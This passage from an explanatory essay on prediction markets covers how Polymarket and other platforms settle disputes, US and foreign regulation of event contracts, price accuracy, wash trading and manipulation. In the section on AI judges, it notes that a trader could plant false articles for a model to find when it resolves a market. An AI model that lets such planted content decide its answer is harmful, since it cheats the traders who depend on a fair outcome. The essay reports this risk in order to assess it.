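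When a single company decides the outcome, customers who object know who made the decision and can complain to the company, its regulator or a court. Polymarket's customers may instead have to argue with a few hundred anonymous accounts. But the company's customers also depend on it alone to decide correctly and to admit its mistakes.

### AI judges

An AI model could read the rules, search the news and report an outcome in minutes. In 2025, Chainlink tested this on 1,660 Polymarket questions. Rahman and colleagues report that the models were right 89.3% of the time, including 99.7% on sports and 84.3% on politics. The models had particular trouble with dates and the order of events. Chainlink sells oracle services, so it has an interest in good results.

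At 89.3% overall accuracy, the models gave about 178 wrong answers out of 1,660. If they had settled these markets with no appeals, they would probably have done much worse than the existing process, in which only about 1% of proposals are challenged. The sports result is far more encouraging, and sports make up a large share of the market.

Wen and colleagues tested five models on a harder set, 259 disputed Polymarket markets that UMA had already resolved. They told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, ran each model three times and took its most common answer.

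| Model | Agreed with UMA | Gave the most consistent class of answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

These figures measure agreement with UMA, not accuracy. A model that correctly answered No on the mineral deal would have counted as wrong. The test also relied on the models to ignore later news, which may have included reports of UMA's decision. Some of the cases may have been fairly easy, because many challenges are to answers proposed too early.

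Both tests used models that are now well behind the best available, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes. But someone with money on a market could still plant false articles for the model to find, which may be cheaper than buying tokens. Rahman and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which AI systems write the news, trade on it and then use the same news to settle the bets.

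An AI judge therefore seems most useful for proposing an initial answer that people can challenge. It would save work on the large majority of markets that nobody disputes, and a mistake would delay payouts rather than deprive someone of their winnings.

### Voting with a review afterwards

Liu and colleagues propose to keep UMA's proposals and votes but add a trusted reviewer who can punish dishonest voters. Their design starts by estimating how much an attacker could gain from the disputed market, using its open interest as an upper limit. If voters need a fraction α of the stake to win, the market needs a total stake of at least

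r = π / α

where π is the attacker's possible gain. At UMA's threshold of 65%, a market with $6.5 million in open interest needs $10 million of stake. An attacker would then have to risk at least $6.5 million to gain $6.5 million.

Voters can commit the same tokens to several markets, but the system must not count them twice. If a holder has $1 million in tokens and two markets each need $600,000, the tokens can secure only one. The other market has to wait or go directly to the reviewer.

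The market pays out as soon as the vote ends, but the winning voters' tokens stay locked. During this time, anyone can put up a bond and ask the reviewer to look at the decision. If the reviewer finds that the vote was wrong, the payout stands, but the dishonest voters lose their stake, which goes to compensate the traders they cheated. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no group of voters can profit from a false outcome in a market that meets the stake requirement.

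Honest voters also need a reason to take part. Each disputed market has a fixed pool of rewards, which voters share in proportion to their stake. If checking the evidence costs a voter $1 of effort, someone with 1% of the stake will join only if the pool is at least $100, while someone with half the stake will join for $2. The cheapest way to get honest voters to take part is therefore to attract a few large holders.

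To estimate the cost, Liu and colleagues took 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets and combined each market's open interest with the stakes of UMA's voters at the time. They simulated three levels of effort:

| Average cost of checking the evidence | Reward pool sufficient for 99% of markets |
|---|---|
| $0.20, roughly the cost of an AI search | About $20 |
| $1, or 5 minutes of a person's time | About $120 |
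| $4, or 20 minutes of a person's time | About $480 |

Even the highest figure is less than one lost $750 deposit. The percentages leave out 24 markets that would have needed more stake than all of UMA's voters had. In those markets, an attacker could have gained more than the value of the tokens needed to control the vote, and UMA doesn't even confiscate a winning attacker's stake.

The low costs depend on generous assumptions. The simulation left out the reviewer's pay and any compensation to voters for having their tokens locked. The security proof assumes that somebody always reports a false result in time and that the reviewer always makes the right decision. Users who distrust companies would have to trust this reviewer, though only in the few cases that reach review. Because a handful of large holders can provide all the stake, the design does little to spread voting power.

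It also assumes that every question has a correct answer that voters can find. The mineral deal question had one, so a reviewer could have punished the people who voted Yes. But the question about Zelenskyy's suit may not have had one, so a reviewer would have had no fair basis for taking anyone's money.

### What Polymarket uses in December 2026

Polymarket still relies on UMA for most questions and on Chainlink for its up-or-down markets, but both could change. In October 2026, Polymarket was testing a new version of its software with interchangeable oracles, according to *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026). Interchangeable oracles should make it easier to use different methods for different kinds of question. The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure* reported that the company also plans to issue its own token, which may replace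 UMA's in disputes. A new token wouldn't solve concentrated voting and conflicts of interest unless people other than large traders held it, or the system could confiscate a dishonest voter's stake.

In early December, Polymarket had a market on whether anyone would move bitcoins from wallets that the research firm Arkham attributes to Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reported that users had challenged two proposed answers of Yes and that the question had gone to final review more than three weeks before the deadline. The transactions are on a public blockchain, but the label on the wallets is Arkham's opinion, and under the market's rules a transaction stops counting if Arkham removes the label.

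## Regulation and who may trade what

In the United States, a contract that pays $1 if the mayor wins re-election could legally be either a derivative or a bet. A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on something else, and a federally registered exchange can offer it in all fifty states. If the contract is a bet, each state decides whether its residents may make it, and many states prohibit bets on elections. Iowa, Intrade, Kalshi and Polymarket each dealt with this differently, which affected who could trade and how much.

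### How an event became a commodity

The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on derivatives, first covered farm goods such as wheat and now covers interest rates, price indexes and, apparently, some events. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), registered exchanges have listed event contracts since the 1990s, at first on subjects such as bankruptcies, insured property losses and rainfall.

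Until 2000, an exchange needed the CFTC's approval for each new contract and had to show that people could reasonably be expected to use the contract for hedging or pricing "on more than an occasional basis". Congress then dropped both requirements. An exchange can now certify that a contract follows the law and list it without waiting for a review.

In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act let the CFTC ban event contracts that it finds contrary to the public interest, but only if they involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or a similar subject that the agency adds by rule. In 2011, the CFTC went further with Rule 40.11, which banned contracts on all five named subjects outright. The law firm Cahill notes that the rule didn't define these subjects and that nearly every attempt to apply it has led to a dispute.

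### Academic exemptions

The universities running the Iowa market and PredictIt avoided registration by getting "no-action" letters. In such a letter, CFTC staff say they won't recommend enforcement as long as the operator meets certain conditions. Iowa's $500 cap and PredictIt's original $850 cap came from those conditions.

Caps this low leave little reward for research. Suppose Ana has worked out that a contract selling for 50 cents is worth 80. With $850 she can buy 1,700 shares, for an expected profit of $510. Under Iowa's cap she could expect $300, and under PredictIt's current cap of $3,500 about $2,100. If the research took a week and she values her week at $5,000, she wouldn't do it under any of these caps unless she could use the results on several contracts.

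CFTC staff can also withdraw a no-action letter. In August 2022, they withdrew PredictIt's and told it to close by February 2023. Traders and academics sued, and in July 2023 a federal appeals court found that the withdrawal was probably unlawful. PredictIt stayed open, but for about a year its customers couldn't be sure that a contract on the 2024 election would last until the election.

### Intrade's US customers

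Intrade was neither registered nor exempt from registration. Its parent company had paid the CFTC a $150,000 penalty in 2005 for offering options to Americans. When the CFTC sued again in November 2012, Intrade told its US customers to close their accounts by the end of the year. It halted trading in March 2013.

Intrade's missing money was the company's own failure, and the lawsuit didn't cause it. But losing its American customers right after a presidential election, when many would have been withdrawing money anyway, could have exposed a shortfall that new deposits had been hiding. No published account is detailed enough to show how much the lawsuit and the missing money each contributed to Intrade's closure.

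### Kalshi registers, then sues

Kalshi took the slow route and applied to become a registered exchange. The CFTC approved its application in November 2020. Registration required Kalshi to monitor its customers' trading and certify every contract, but it also allowed Kalshi to advertise, take dollars from bank accounts and work with brokers.

Although Kalshi was registered with the CFTC, the agency barred it in 2023 from listing contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. The agency argued that a contract "involves" gaming if trading it amounts to gaming, and that staking money on an election is gaming. It also argued that the contracts involved unlawful activity, because many states ban bets on elections.

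Kalshi replied that only the underlying event matters, and that a contract on Congress involves an election, which, unlike a football match, isn't a game. In September 2024, a federal district court in Washington agreed with Kalshi. Another weakness of the agency's argument about state law was that it could have applied to contracts on inflation or the weather, since some states ban betting on almost any uncertain event.

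The ruling came about two months before the presidential election, and Kalshi quickly listed contracts on the election. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, after a change of administration.

Exchanges began listing sports contracts without such a ruling. In January 2025 the CFTC began reviewing another exchange's contracts on sports championships and asked it to suspend trading. The exchange refused, and the agency took no further action. The Congressional Research Service found that the CFTC has opened no reviews of this kind under its current leadership. Registered exchanges listed an average of five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, 131 in 2021, and about 1,600 in 2025.

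### Polymarket leaves and returns

Polymarket opened in June 2020 without registering. In an order of January 3, 2022, the CFTC counted more than 900 markets and described their contracts as options that only a registered exchange could offer. Polymarket agreed to pay $1.4 million and to wind down the markets that broke the rules. The smart contracts made no difference to the agency, because a company had chosen the questions and run the website. In its announcement, the CFTC said the law applied regardless of the technology.

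Polymarket then moved its exchange offshore and blocked US users, but anyone could get around the block by hiding their location with a VPN, which routes internet traffic through another country. On November 13, 2024, a week after the presidential election, FBI agents searched the New York home of Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, and took his phone. Prosecutors were reportedly investigating whether the company had let Americans trade. Prosecutors and the CFTC closed their inquiries in July 2025 without bringing charges.

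Later that month, Polymarket announced that it was buying QCEX, a small exchange and clearinghouse, for $112 million. The CFTC had registered the exchange on July 9, so the purchase would give Polymarket a license as well as a business. In November 2025 the agency amended the registration to let customers trade through brokers, and the US service opened in December.

The CFTC has continued to scrutinize Polymarket since then. PYMNTS's *CFTC Investigation of Polymarket Broadens Compliance Questions for Prediction Markets* (2026) described a reported new investigation in July.

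### Assassination markets on Augur

Augur was supposed to work without an office, a founder or a bank account, all of which Polymarket had. In July 2018, its first month, users opened markets on whether Donald Trump and several other famous people would die or be killed before the end of the year.

Such a market can work as a bounty. Suppose ten people want a senator dead. Each bets $1,000 that the senator will survive the year, at 98 cents a share. Someone who plans to kill the senator buys the other side at 2 cents a share, for about $204 in total. If the senator dies that year, the killer collects about $10,200, nearly all of it from the ten bettors, who can claim they were only betting that the senator would live. The writer Jim Bell proposed a version of this scheme in a 1995 essay.

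Augur's assassination markets attracted far too little money to pay for a murder, but they were still a clear legal problem because assassination is one of the five subjects that Congress listed. On a registered exchange, a staff member would have had to certify the contract, and the CFTC could have ordered the exchange to remove it. Nobody certified Augur's contracts, and the foundation behind the software said it couldn't remove them. Websites that displayed Augur's markets could hide the worst ones, but the contracts stayed on the blockchain.

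Regulators then had to decide whom to hold responsible. In an October 2018 speech, CFTC commissioner Brian Quintenz suggested that the people who wrote a smart contract could be liable if they could reasonably foresee that Americans would use it to break the agency's rules. Augur's developers were in a weak position under that test because they had said the software's purpose was to allow markets on any topic. Yet the CFTC never brought a case against them.

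The CFTC later sued another decentralized platform, Ooki DAO, which offered leveraged cryptocurrency trading and put decisions to a vote of its token holders. It sued the voters as an association. Nobody appeared in court to defend the association, and in June 2023 a judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. That lack of a defense makes the case a weak precedent, but it should still worry holders of tokens such as REP and UMA, who vote on which side of a contract gets paid.

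### The rule of December 4, 2026

Rule 40.11's plain wording seemed to forbid sports contracts, but exchanges listed thousands of them while the rule remained in effect. In 2024, the CFTC proposed to make the ban explicit and extend it to elections, but it withdrew that proposal in February 2026. In June it published a nearly opposite proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), and it approved the final version on December 4.

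The final rule removes the automatic ban. The CFTC now has to decide whether a particular contract is contrary to the public interest, and it can do so only if the contract involves a listed activity. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) explains that a contract involves a listed activity only when something that happens in that activity determines the payout. Kalshi won with essentially this argument in 2024.

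The rule also finally defines gaming as an activity that is done for recreation or entertainment, follows rules, and has measurable outcomes that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. The definition covers sports but not elections. Including sports was awkward for the exchanges, because some of them, and the CFTC itself, had argued in court that sports contracts weren't gaming.

But the agency doesn't expect to block most of them. William Havemann, a Milbank lawyer representing Kalshi, quoted the final rule in a letter to an appeals court. According to the passages reproduced in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026), contracts on the overall results of professional and college events are "unlikely to be found to be contrary to the public interest". Havemann has a client to defend, but his account matches the June proposal.

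| The contract pays if... | Listed subject | Expected treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor wins re-election | None | Outside this review |
| A college team wins its championship | Gaming | Probably allowed |
| A quarterback is injured | Gaming | Probably blocked |
| A roulette ball lands on red | Gaming | Probably blocked |
| One country invades another by June | War | Almost certainly blocked |
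| An assassin kills a president | Assassination | Almost certainly blocked |

The CFTC weighs several factors, including a contract's use for hedging, the risk of manipulation and how clearly the rules settle the outcome. In the June proposal, it also counted useful information as a benefit, even if nobody hedges with the contract. It gave the example of hotels and restaurants that could plan around a local team's chances. The proposal was also favorable to contracts on the timing or content of new laws, because businesses could use them to insure against policy changes.

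The CFTC has to start a review within 10 days of a contract's listing and put its concerns in writing by day 15, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). The exchange can respond and propose changes by day 30. Staff may recommend a decision by day 60, and the commissioners may issue an order by day 90. If they issue no order, the contract may stay listed. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* pointed out that, under the June version, people could already be trading a contract that the agency later found unacceptable. A contract on Sunday's football match would end before the first deadline, so a review of such a short contract can only affect later contracts of the same kind.

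Contracts on political leaders are a harder case. The Khamenei market described earlier was on whether he would be "out" by a certain date. Its wording didn't mention assassination, but it would pay if he was killed as well as if he resigned. A US exchange could exclude death from such a contract, but then the price would no longer reflect the full chance that the leader leaves office, which would make it much less useful to a government planning for a change of leadership.

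The final rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the *Federal Register*. A day before approving it, the CFTC proposed a separate 226-page set of consumer protections. Gayed reports that these would restrict undisclosed influencer promotions, "risk-free" trading bonuses, displays that look like a bookmaker's odds, and credit card deposits.

### Names behind the trades

On November 23, the CFTC also approved a rule on what exchanges must report about fully collateralized event contracts, for which traders put up the whole possible loss in advance, as Ana and Ben did. According to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026), the rule moves these contracts to the futures reporting system starting January 29, 2027, and requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities.

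When accounts carry names, the CFTC can tell whether five accounts belong to one person, or whether a trader works for the company the contract is about. A public blockchain shows every trade, often in more detail than an exchange publishes, but identifies traders only by address. Sztorc's anonymous users therefore could not trade on a registered exchange, however decentralized its software was.

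### States against the CFTC

States have long licensed and taxed gambling, and they consider a contract on a football match a sports bet. Exchanges answer that their contracts are swaps, and that only the CFTC can regulate swaps listed on a registered exchange. The Dodd-Frank definition of a swap includes contracts whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

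Almost any event has some economic consequence. A home team's win sells more beer, so contracts on its matches seem to qualify as swaps. But ordinary sportsbook bets would then seem to qualify too, and sportsbooks would be breaking federal law because they aren't registered exchanges. This makes such a broad reading of the definition hard to believe. In October 2026, the CFTC tried to resolve the problem by rule. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) describes two measures. One exempts licensed sportsbooks, and the other, which is still only proposed, would write event contracts into the definition.

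Appeals courts disagree about who is right:

- **April 2026:** The Third Circuit, in a case from New Jersey, sides with Kalshi and finds that the CFTC has exclusive authority.
- **August 2026:** The Ninth Circuit, in a case from Nevada, finds that Kalshi's sports contracts are wagers and not swaps. It sends the question of election contracts back to a lower court.
- **September 2026:** The Ninth Circuit finds that two California tribes will probably succeed in their claim that Kalshi's sports contracts on tribal land break the federal law on tribal gaming.

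The judges in the August decision left open whether states can regulate election contracts, so a state that can ban football contracts may turn out to have no power over contracts on a mayoral election. NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026) was therefore too broad in summarizing the decision as giving states the power to regulate the whole industry.

On September 2, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to take its case. *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Ohio led 38 other states and the District of Columbia in supporting the request. By early November, appeals courts had split two to one and three petitions were waiting at the Supreme Court, according to *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (Vladeck, 2026). The CFTC had sued Utah in late October to stop it from enforcing its gambling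 laws against Kalshi. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies.

*Kalshi Doesn't Want SCOTUS To Take Case Yet, But Nevada Does* (Gouker, 2026) reports that Kalshi now wants the Supreme Court to wait, and that it told the court on December 7 that the CFTC's new rules should change the case dramatically. Havemann made a similar argument to the Ninth Circuit, whose judges had relied on the old wording of Rule 40.11 and had said their reading would hold until the CFTC amended the rule. He has a point about that part of the ruling, but the judges also found that sports contracts aren't swaps, and the December rule doesn't change the definition of a swap. The October proposal would change that definition, though courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law.

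A loss for Kalshi would affect more than sports fans. Sports made up 58% of its volume in November 2026, down from 91% at the start of the year, according to a Macquarie analyst whom Sieroty quotes. If states could ban sports contracts, Kalshi would lose many of the gamblers who attract professional traders, some of whom also trade contracts on politics and economics.

### Britain, France and Singapore

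Britain treats a contract on an election as a bet and allows it. The Gambling Commission licenses exchanges such as Betfair, where customers bet against one another much as they do on Polymarket. But in 2019, Britain's financial regulator banned firms from selling ordinary consumers binary options, which pay a fixed sum if, say, a stock index rises. A British company is therefore better off calling its contracts gambling, while American companies look for a way to have theirs treated as finance.

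France licenses online betting only on sports and horse racing. Its gambling regulator began examining Polymarket in November 2024, after a French trader won tens of millions of dollars on the US election, and Polymarket stopped French users from trading that month. Singapore blocked the website in January 2025. Only Singapore Pools may take online bets there, and customers of an unlicensed site risk a fine of up to S$10,000 and six months in prison.

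A platform without a license can therefore lose users one country at a time, even if its smart contracts keep running. Residents of those countries can still use the contracts directly, but most won't learn how just to place a bet.

### How much the law held markets back

Legal limits largely explain the size of the academic markets. An Iowa contract could have at most 2,000 traders with $500 each, so it could never have attracted more than $1 million. The law also took away Intrade's American customers and kept US exchanges from listing election contracts until 2024.

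Regulation explains much less about Augur. No regulator ever shut Augur down or blocked its contracts, and its users could bet on anything, yet most of them left within a month. Few people used it even in countries where election betting was legal. Regulation may still have had an indirect effect. Augur badly needed market makers, and a professional trading firm would have risked its license by joining an unregulated platform with assassination markets on it. Nobody seems to have asked such firms why they stayed away. But a firm that only wanted to make money had a simpler reason to ignore Augur, because hardly anyone was there to trade with.

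Polymarket's history is also hard to reconcile with the idea that US law kept these markets small. It reached $3.0 billion of political trading in one month while Americans were officially excluded. Some of that money surely came from Americans using VPNs, and blockchain records can't show how much. The ban wasn't the main obstacle in either case, because either Americans evaded it on a large scale or the market reached this size mostly without them.

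The law mattered more to Kalshi, because it had kept out elections and sports, the subjects that later brought in the gamblers.

Today a US exchange can offer contracts on football, elections and the date of a new law, but it almost certainly can't list one on whether a war will start or terrorists will attack a port. An intelligence analyst might want forecasts of such events. A forecasting tournament that takes no stakes can ask for them, because it involves neither a derivative that the CFTC could block nor a bet that a state could ban.

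## How accurate market prices are

If a market prices a mayor's re-election at 70 cents and the mayor loses, the price may still have been right, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Researchers therefore judge prices across many contracts. The most direct test, called calibration, is to collect every contract that traded at about 70 cents and check whether about 70% of them paid out.

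Calibration alone is a weak test. Le (2026) found in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* that 38.1% of Kalshi's resolved contracts ended in Yes. A site that quoted 38% for all of them would have been almost perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier score would show this, because the site would score about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

Researchers also measure accuracy less directly, by checking how quickly prices react to news and whether platforms agree on the price of the same contract. Two platforms can agree on an inaccurate price, but if one gives the mayor a 60% chance of winning and the other gives 70%, at least one is wrong.

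### One election is one result

A week before the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket's Trump contract traded at 66.7 cents (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, 2026), while most polls showed a near tie. After Trump won, *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025) concluded that Polymarket had been better than polling, particularly in the swing states.

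Trump's 2024 win is only weak evidence that the market was more accurate than the polls. Suppose someone thought the market's 66.7% chance of a Trump win and a pollster's 50% were equally likely to be right. His win was 1.33 times as likely if the market was right, so it should raise their confidence in the market from 50% to only 57%. The swing state results add little, because polls tend to miss in the same direction in all of them.

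In the same week, Polymarket gave Kamala Harris a 72.9% chance of winning the popular vote, which she lost. That forecast was less accurate than a 50% forecast would have been, but one contract is too little evidence to judge the accuracy of markets in general.

### The score depends on the day

Trump's popular-vote contract traded at 27.7 cents seven days before it ended and at 99.7 cents one day before. The first price has a Brier score of 0.52, which is very poor, and the second has a score near zero. The score most likely improved because the votes had come in, not because traders had become better at forecasting.

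A score taken an hour before the market closes makes the market look even more accurate. If television has already reported the mayor's victory, a price of 99 cents scores 0.0001, but anyone who saw the report could have made the same forecast. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found in *Makers and Takers* that the average error across Kalshi fell smoothly as closing time approached, then dropped steeply on the last day. Someone who has to make a decision months ahead needs the scores of the early prices.

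Long shots also make a platform look more accurate. If it lists 20 candidates and 18 of them trade at 1 cent, those 18 prices will usually all get nearly perfect scores. About two-thirds of the prices in the Kalshi data were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) praises an analysis of Polymarket that relies on Brier scores. The first things to check in any such analysis are how early the analyst took the prices and how many of the questions were hard.

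In *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025), Sethi, Seager and colleagues compared three statistical models with a prediction market on the November 2024 elections. They argue that averaging the score over every day of a campaign can reward a flawed model. Suppose a model raises the mayor's chance of winning from 60% to 80% after every good poll, and always falls back within days. If the mayor wins, each jump improves the model's average score, although anyone could have predicted the fall.

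### Four platforms in the last weeks of 2024

*Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets on the Iowa market, Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket during the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets, 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's predicted the outcome better than chance. This roughly means that a market's price was above 50 cents if the event happened and below 50 cents if it didn't.

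Kalshi's spokesman, Jack Such, told DL News that the study misunderstood prediction markets and should have measured calibration (*Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*). His objection to the percentages was fair, because a platform that listed only contracts with a true probability of 67%, and priced them all at 67 cents, would be "right" 67% of the time despite being perfectly calibrated. Polymarket also listed more questions on exact winning margins and on words a candidate might say. Once Clinton and Huang accounted for the type of question, Polymarket and Kalshi no longer differed significantly in accuracy, according to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025).

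PredictIt remained more accurate than both despite its $850 betting cap. This is some evidence against the theory that larger stakes make prices more accurate, but the comparison covers only one election.

Clinton replied that accuracy wasn't the main point. He was more troubled that the same contract had different prices on different platforms, and that its daily price changes on those platforms were largely unrelated. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the Harris and Trump prices didn't add up to $1. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a price that rose one day tended to fall the next.

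Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. As with the Iowa prices in 2016, prices that add up to slightly more or less than $1 may offer no profit after fees and the gap between bid and ask. News that made a very close race less likely could properly raise the prices of both "Democrats win by 6–7%" and "Republicans win by 6–7%", though Clinton and Huang thought it was an error that the two sometimes moved in the same direction. The daily reversals are stronger evidence, because if a price already reflects everything people know, nobody should be able to predict its next move from its last one.

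### Calibration by topic and time

Le used a much larger sample, 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each topic and time before closing, the study fitted this equation:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the price and P is how often the event happened at that price. If a is 0 and b is 1, calibration is perfect. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so favorites are too cheap and long shots too expensive. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme. These are the values of b for Kalshi:

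| Topic | 3–6 hours before closing | 2–7 days | More than a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.32 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 0.90 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.73 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

At b = 1.83, a political contract priced at 70 cents a few days before closing had about an 83% chance of paying out. On Polymarket, where b averaged 1.45 for politics, a contract at the same price had about a 77% chance. Polymarket's sports and cryptocurrency prices were close to correct on average.

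Correcting every political price by this formula would be a mistake. The political contracts on Kalshi covered only 850 events, many of them connected, so a few surprising elections could shift the result. Le estimates that about half of the variation in b is noise.

Politics also shows how calibration and Brier scores can disagree. The average gap between price and frequency was 11.7 percentage points in politics and only 0.8 in sports, yet politics had the better Brier score, 0.119 against 0.185. The score has three parts:

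Brier score = calibration error − separation + unpredictability

The Brier score, where lower is better, equals calibration error minus separation plus unpredictability. Separation measures how well prices distinguish events that happen from events that don't, and unpredictability is the score from always quoting the average frequency. The score is 0.024 − 0.147 + 0.242 = 0.119 for politics and 0.000 − 0.063 + 0.248 = 0.185 for sports. Political prices were too close to 50%, but their separation was much higher than that of sports prices.

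According to Bürgi and colleagues, Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found in 2013 that Intrade's favorites were too cheap and its long shots too expensive well over ten days before closing. They found no significant bias near the close. They argued that traders won't pay full value for a near-certain win when the payout is far in the future, because it is worth less today.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Bürgi and colleagues found the same bias on Kalshi in contracts' last ten days. They studied 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025, each with at least $1,000 of trading. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money. Small pricing errors can cause large percentage losses on such contracts. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its price is only 2 cents too high, but the buyer loses 40% on average before fees.

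The two studies disagree about politics. For Le it was by far the worst-calibrated topic, whereas Bürgi and colleagues found a smaller bias there than in most other categories. The difference may come from how they count. The smaller bias comes from at most one price per contract per day, so a quiet contract matters as much as a busy one. Le's figures give more weight to heavy trading, and in politics the trades of more than 100 contracts had a b of 1.74, against 1.19 for trades of a single contract. (On Polymarket this difference could be chance.)

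### Which platform moves first

In *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, Aktuğ and Torul (2026) compared Trump's odds on nine platforms at five-minute intervals from January to November 2024. They estimated how much of the lasting movement in the odds started on each platform. Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair together accounted for nearly 85%, and no bookmaker accounted for more than 11%. Polymarket led at five-minute intervals and Betfair at hourly intervals.

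Polymarket's customers may explain its speed better than the automated market maker to which Aktuğ and Torul attribute it, since Polymarket had switched to an order book in late 2022. Other research, summarized by Mahrous and Di Pietro, found that the more liquid platform tends to lead and that Polymarket is usually ahead of Kalshi.

Prices for the same result differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points across the nine platforms. Part of that gap is probably the bookmakers' profit margin, which the study left in the odds. The rest may have persisted because few people could legally trade on all of the platforms, and moving money between them took time. A platform whose prices move first isn't necessarily accurate, because it may be reacting to a false rumor.

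### Wash trading

A wash trader buys from and sells to themselves to make a market look busy. On Polymarket, most trades carried no fee, and many users expected the company to issue a token someday and reward its heaviest traders. Columbia University researchers Sirolly, Ma, Kanoria and Sethi looked for groups of accounts that traded mostly with one another. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (2025), their paper, estimates that about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over three years was fake, peaking at almost 60% in December 2024.

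*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* gives a much lower figure, with 0.97% of trading suspicious in the median of its 600 markets and 22.2% in the worst. But it counted only accounts that traded with themselves or immediately reversed a trade with the same partner. This would have missed anyone who spread the trades over several accounts, so the figure is a minimum.

Wash trading mostly doesn't affect prices. Someone who sells to themselves at 54 cents has no reason to prefer 60, and if they tried 60, a stranger might take the other side. But wash trading does inflate volume figures, which readers and journalists often treat as a sign of reliability.

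### One large trader

In the fall of 2024, a French trader known as Théo bet about $42 million on Republican victories through four Polymarket accounts. At one point he held more than 20% of the Yes shares on Trump, while the largest holder on the Harris side had 7%. According to DL News, Clinton and Huang object that without a cap on stakes, one person's opinion can look like a crowd's.

Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) had earlier defended Théo, who stood to make almost $50 million, because he had pushed the price toward the right answer. But Trump's win is only one result, and a rich man who was wrong would have moved the price just as far. The better defense is that Théo had paid for private polls asking people how they expected their neighbors to vote, as the Wall Street Journal learned. These markets are supposed to reward such costly research, and a trader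 under Iowa's $500 cap could never have earned enough to pay for it.

At the time, though, readers couldn't tell whether the price reflected new polling or one man's overconfidence. Tsang and Yang (2026) also found that large traders were important in October, so a careful reader could at least have known that the late rise didn't come from thousands of people independently changing their minds.

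### Deliberate manipulation

Some people might lose money on purpose to change a price. Good Authority repeats a scenario from the political scientist Andy Hall, in which a foreign government's fund buys shares in JD Vance before the 2028 election so that CNN will report his surge. CNN and CNBC agreed in December 2025 to use Kalshi's data.

The usual reply is that a manipulator is one more noise trader. If the fund pushes Vance from 50 to 60 cents without new information, anyone who sells to it at 60 gains 10 cents a share on average, so other traders can profit by correcting the price. They will do so only if they notice the move, have the money to trade against it and feel sure that the fund has no private information.

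Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi tested whether prices recover from manipulation in a field experiment, *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025). They made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, where people bet play money, and recorded the prices every hour. The effects of their trades faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more volume or an outside source of probabilities were harder to move. Traders might correct prices faster with real money at stake, but many of Polymarket's markets have so few traders that I wouldn't count on it.

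Manipulators can also plant false evidence. During Polymarket's five-day market on the HBO documentary about Bitcoin's inventor, someone took over a dormant X account, and others circulated a fake HBO email and fake closing credits. Rahman and colleagues found that this false evidence hardly moved the price, while true reports did. The result is encouraging, but the market was unusually busy and had unusually many Bitcoin experts.

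In the shortest cryptocurrency contracts, a trader can change the outcome itself. Chainlink's feed combines prices from many exchanges, but *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains why an attacker may need to move the price on only one. Over five minutes, other traders keep the price on the largest exchange within a few hundredths of a percent of the combined price. If bitcoin is almost exactly at its opening price, a push on that exchange can decide the contract. Mahrous and Di Pietro report that researchers found such manipulation in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts but none in the fifteen-minute version, so a longer contract may be a simple defense.

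### Prices that contradict each other

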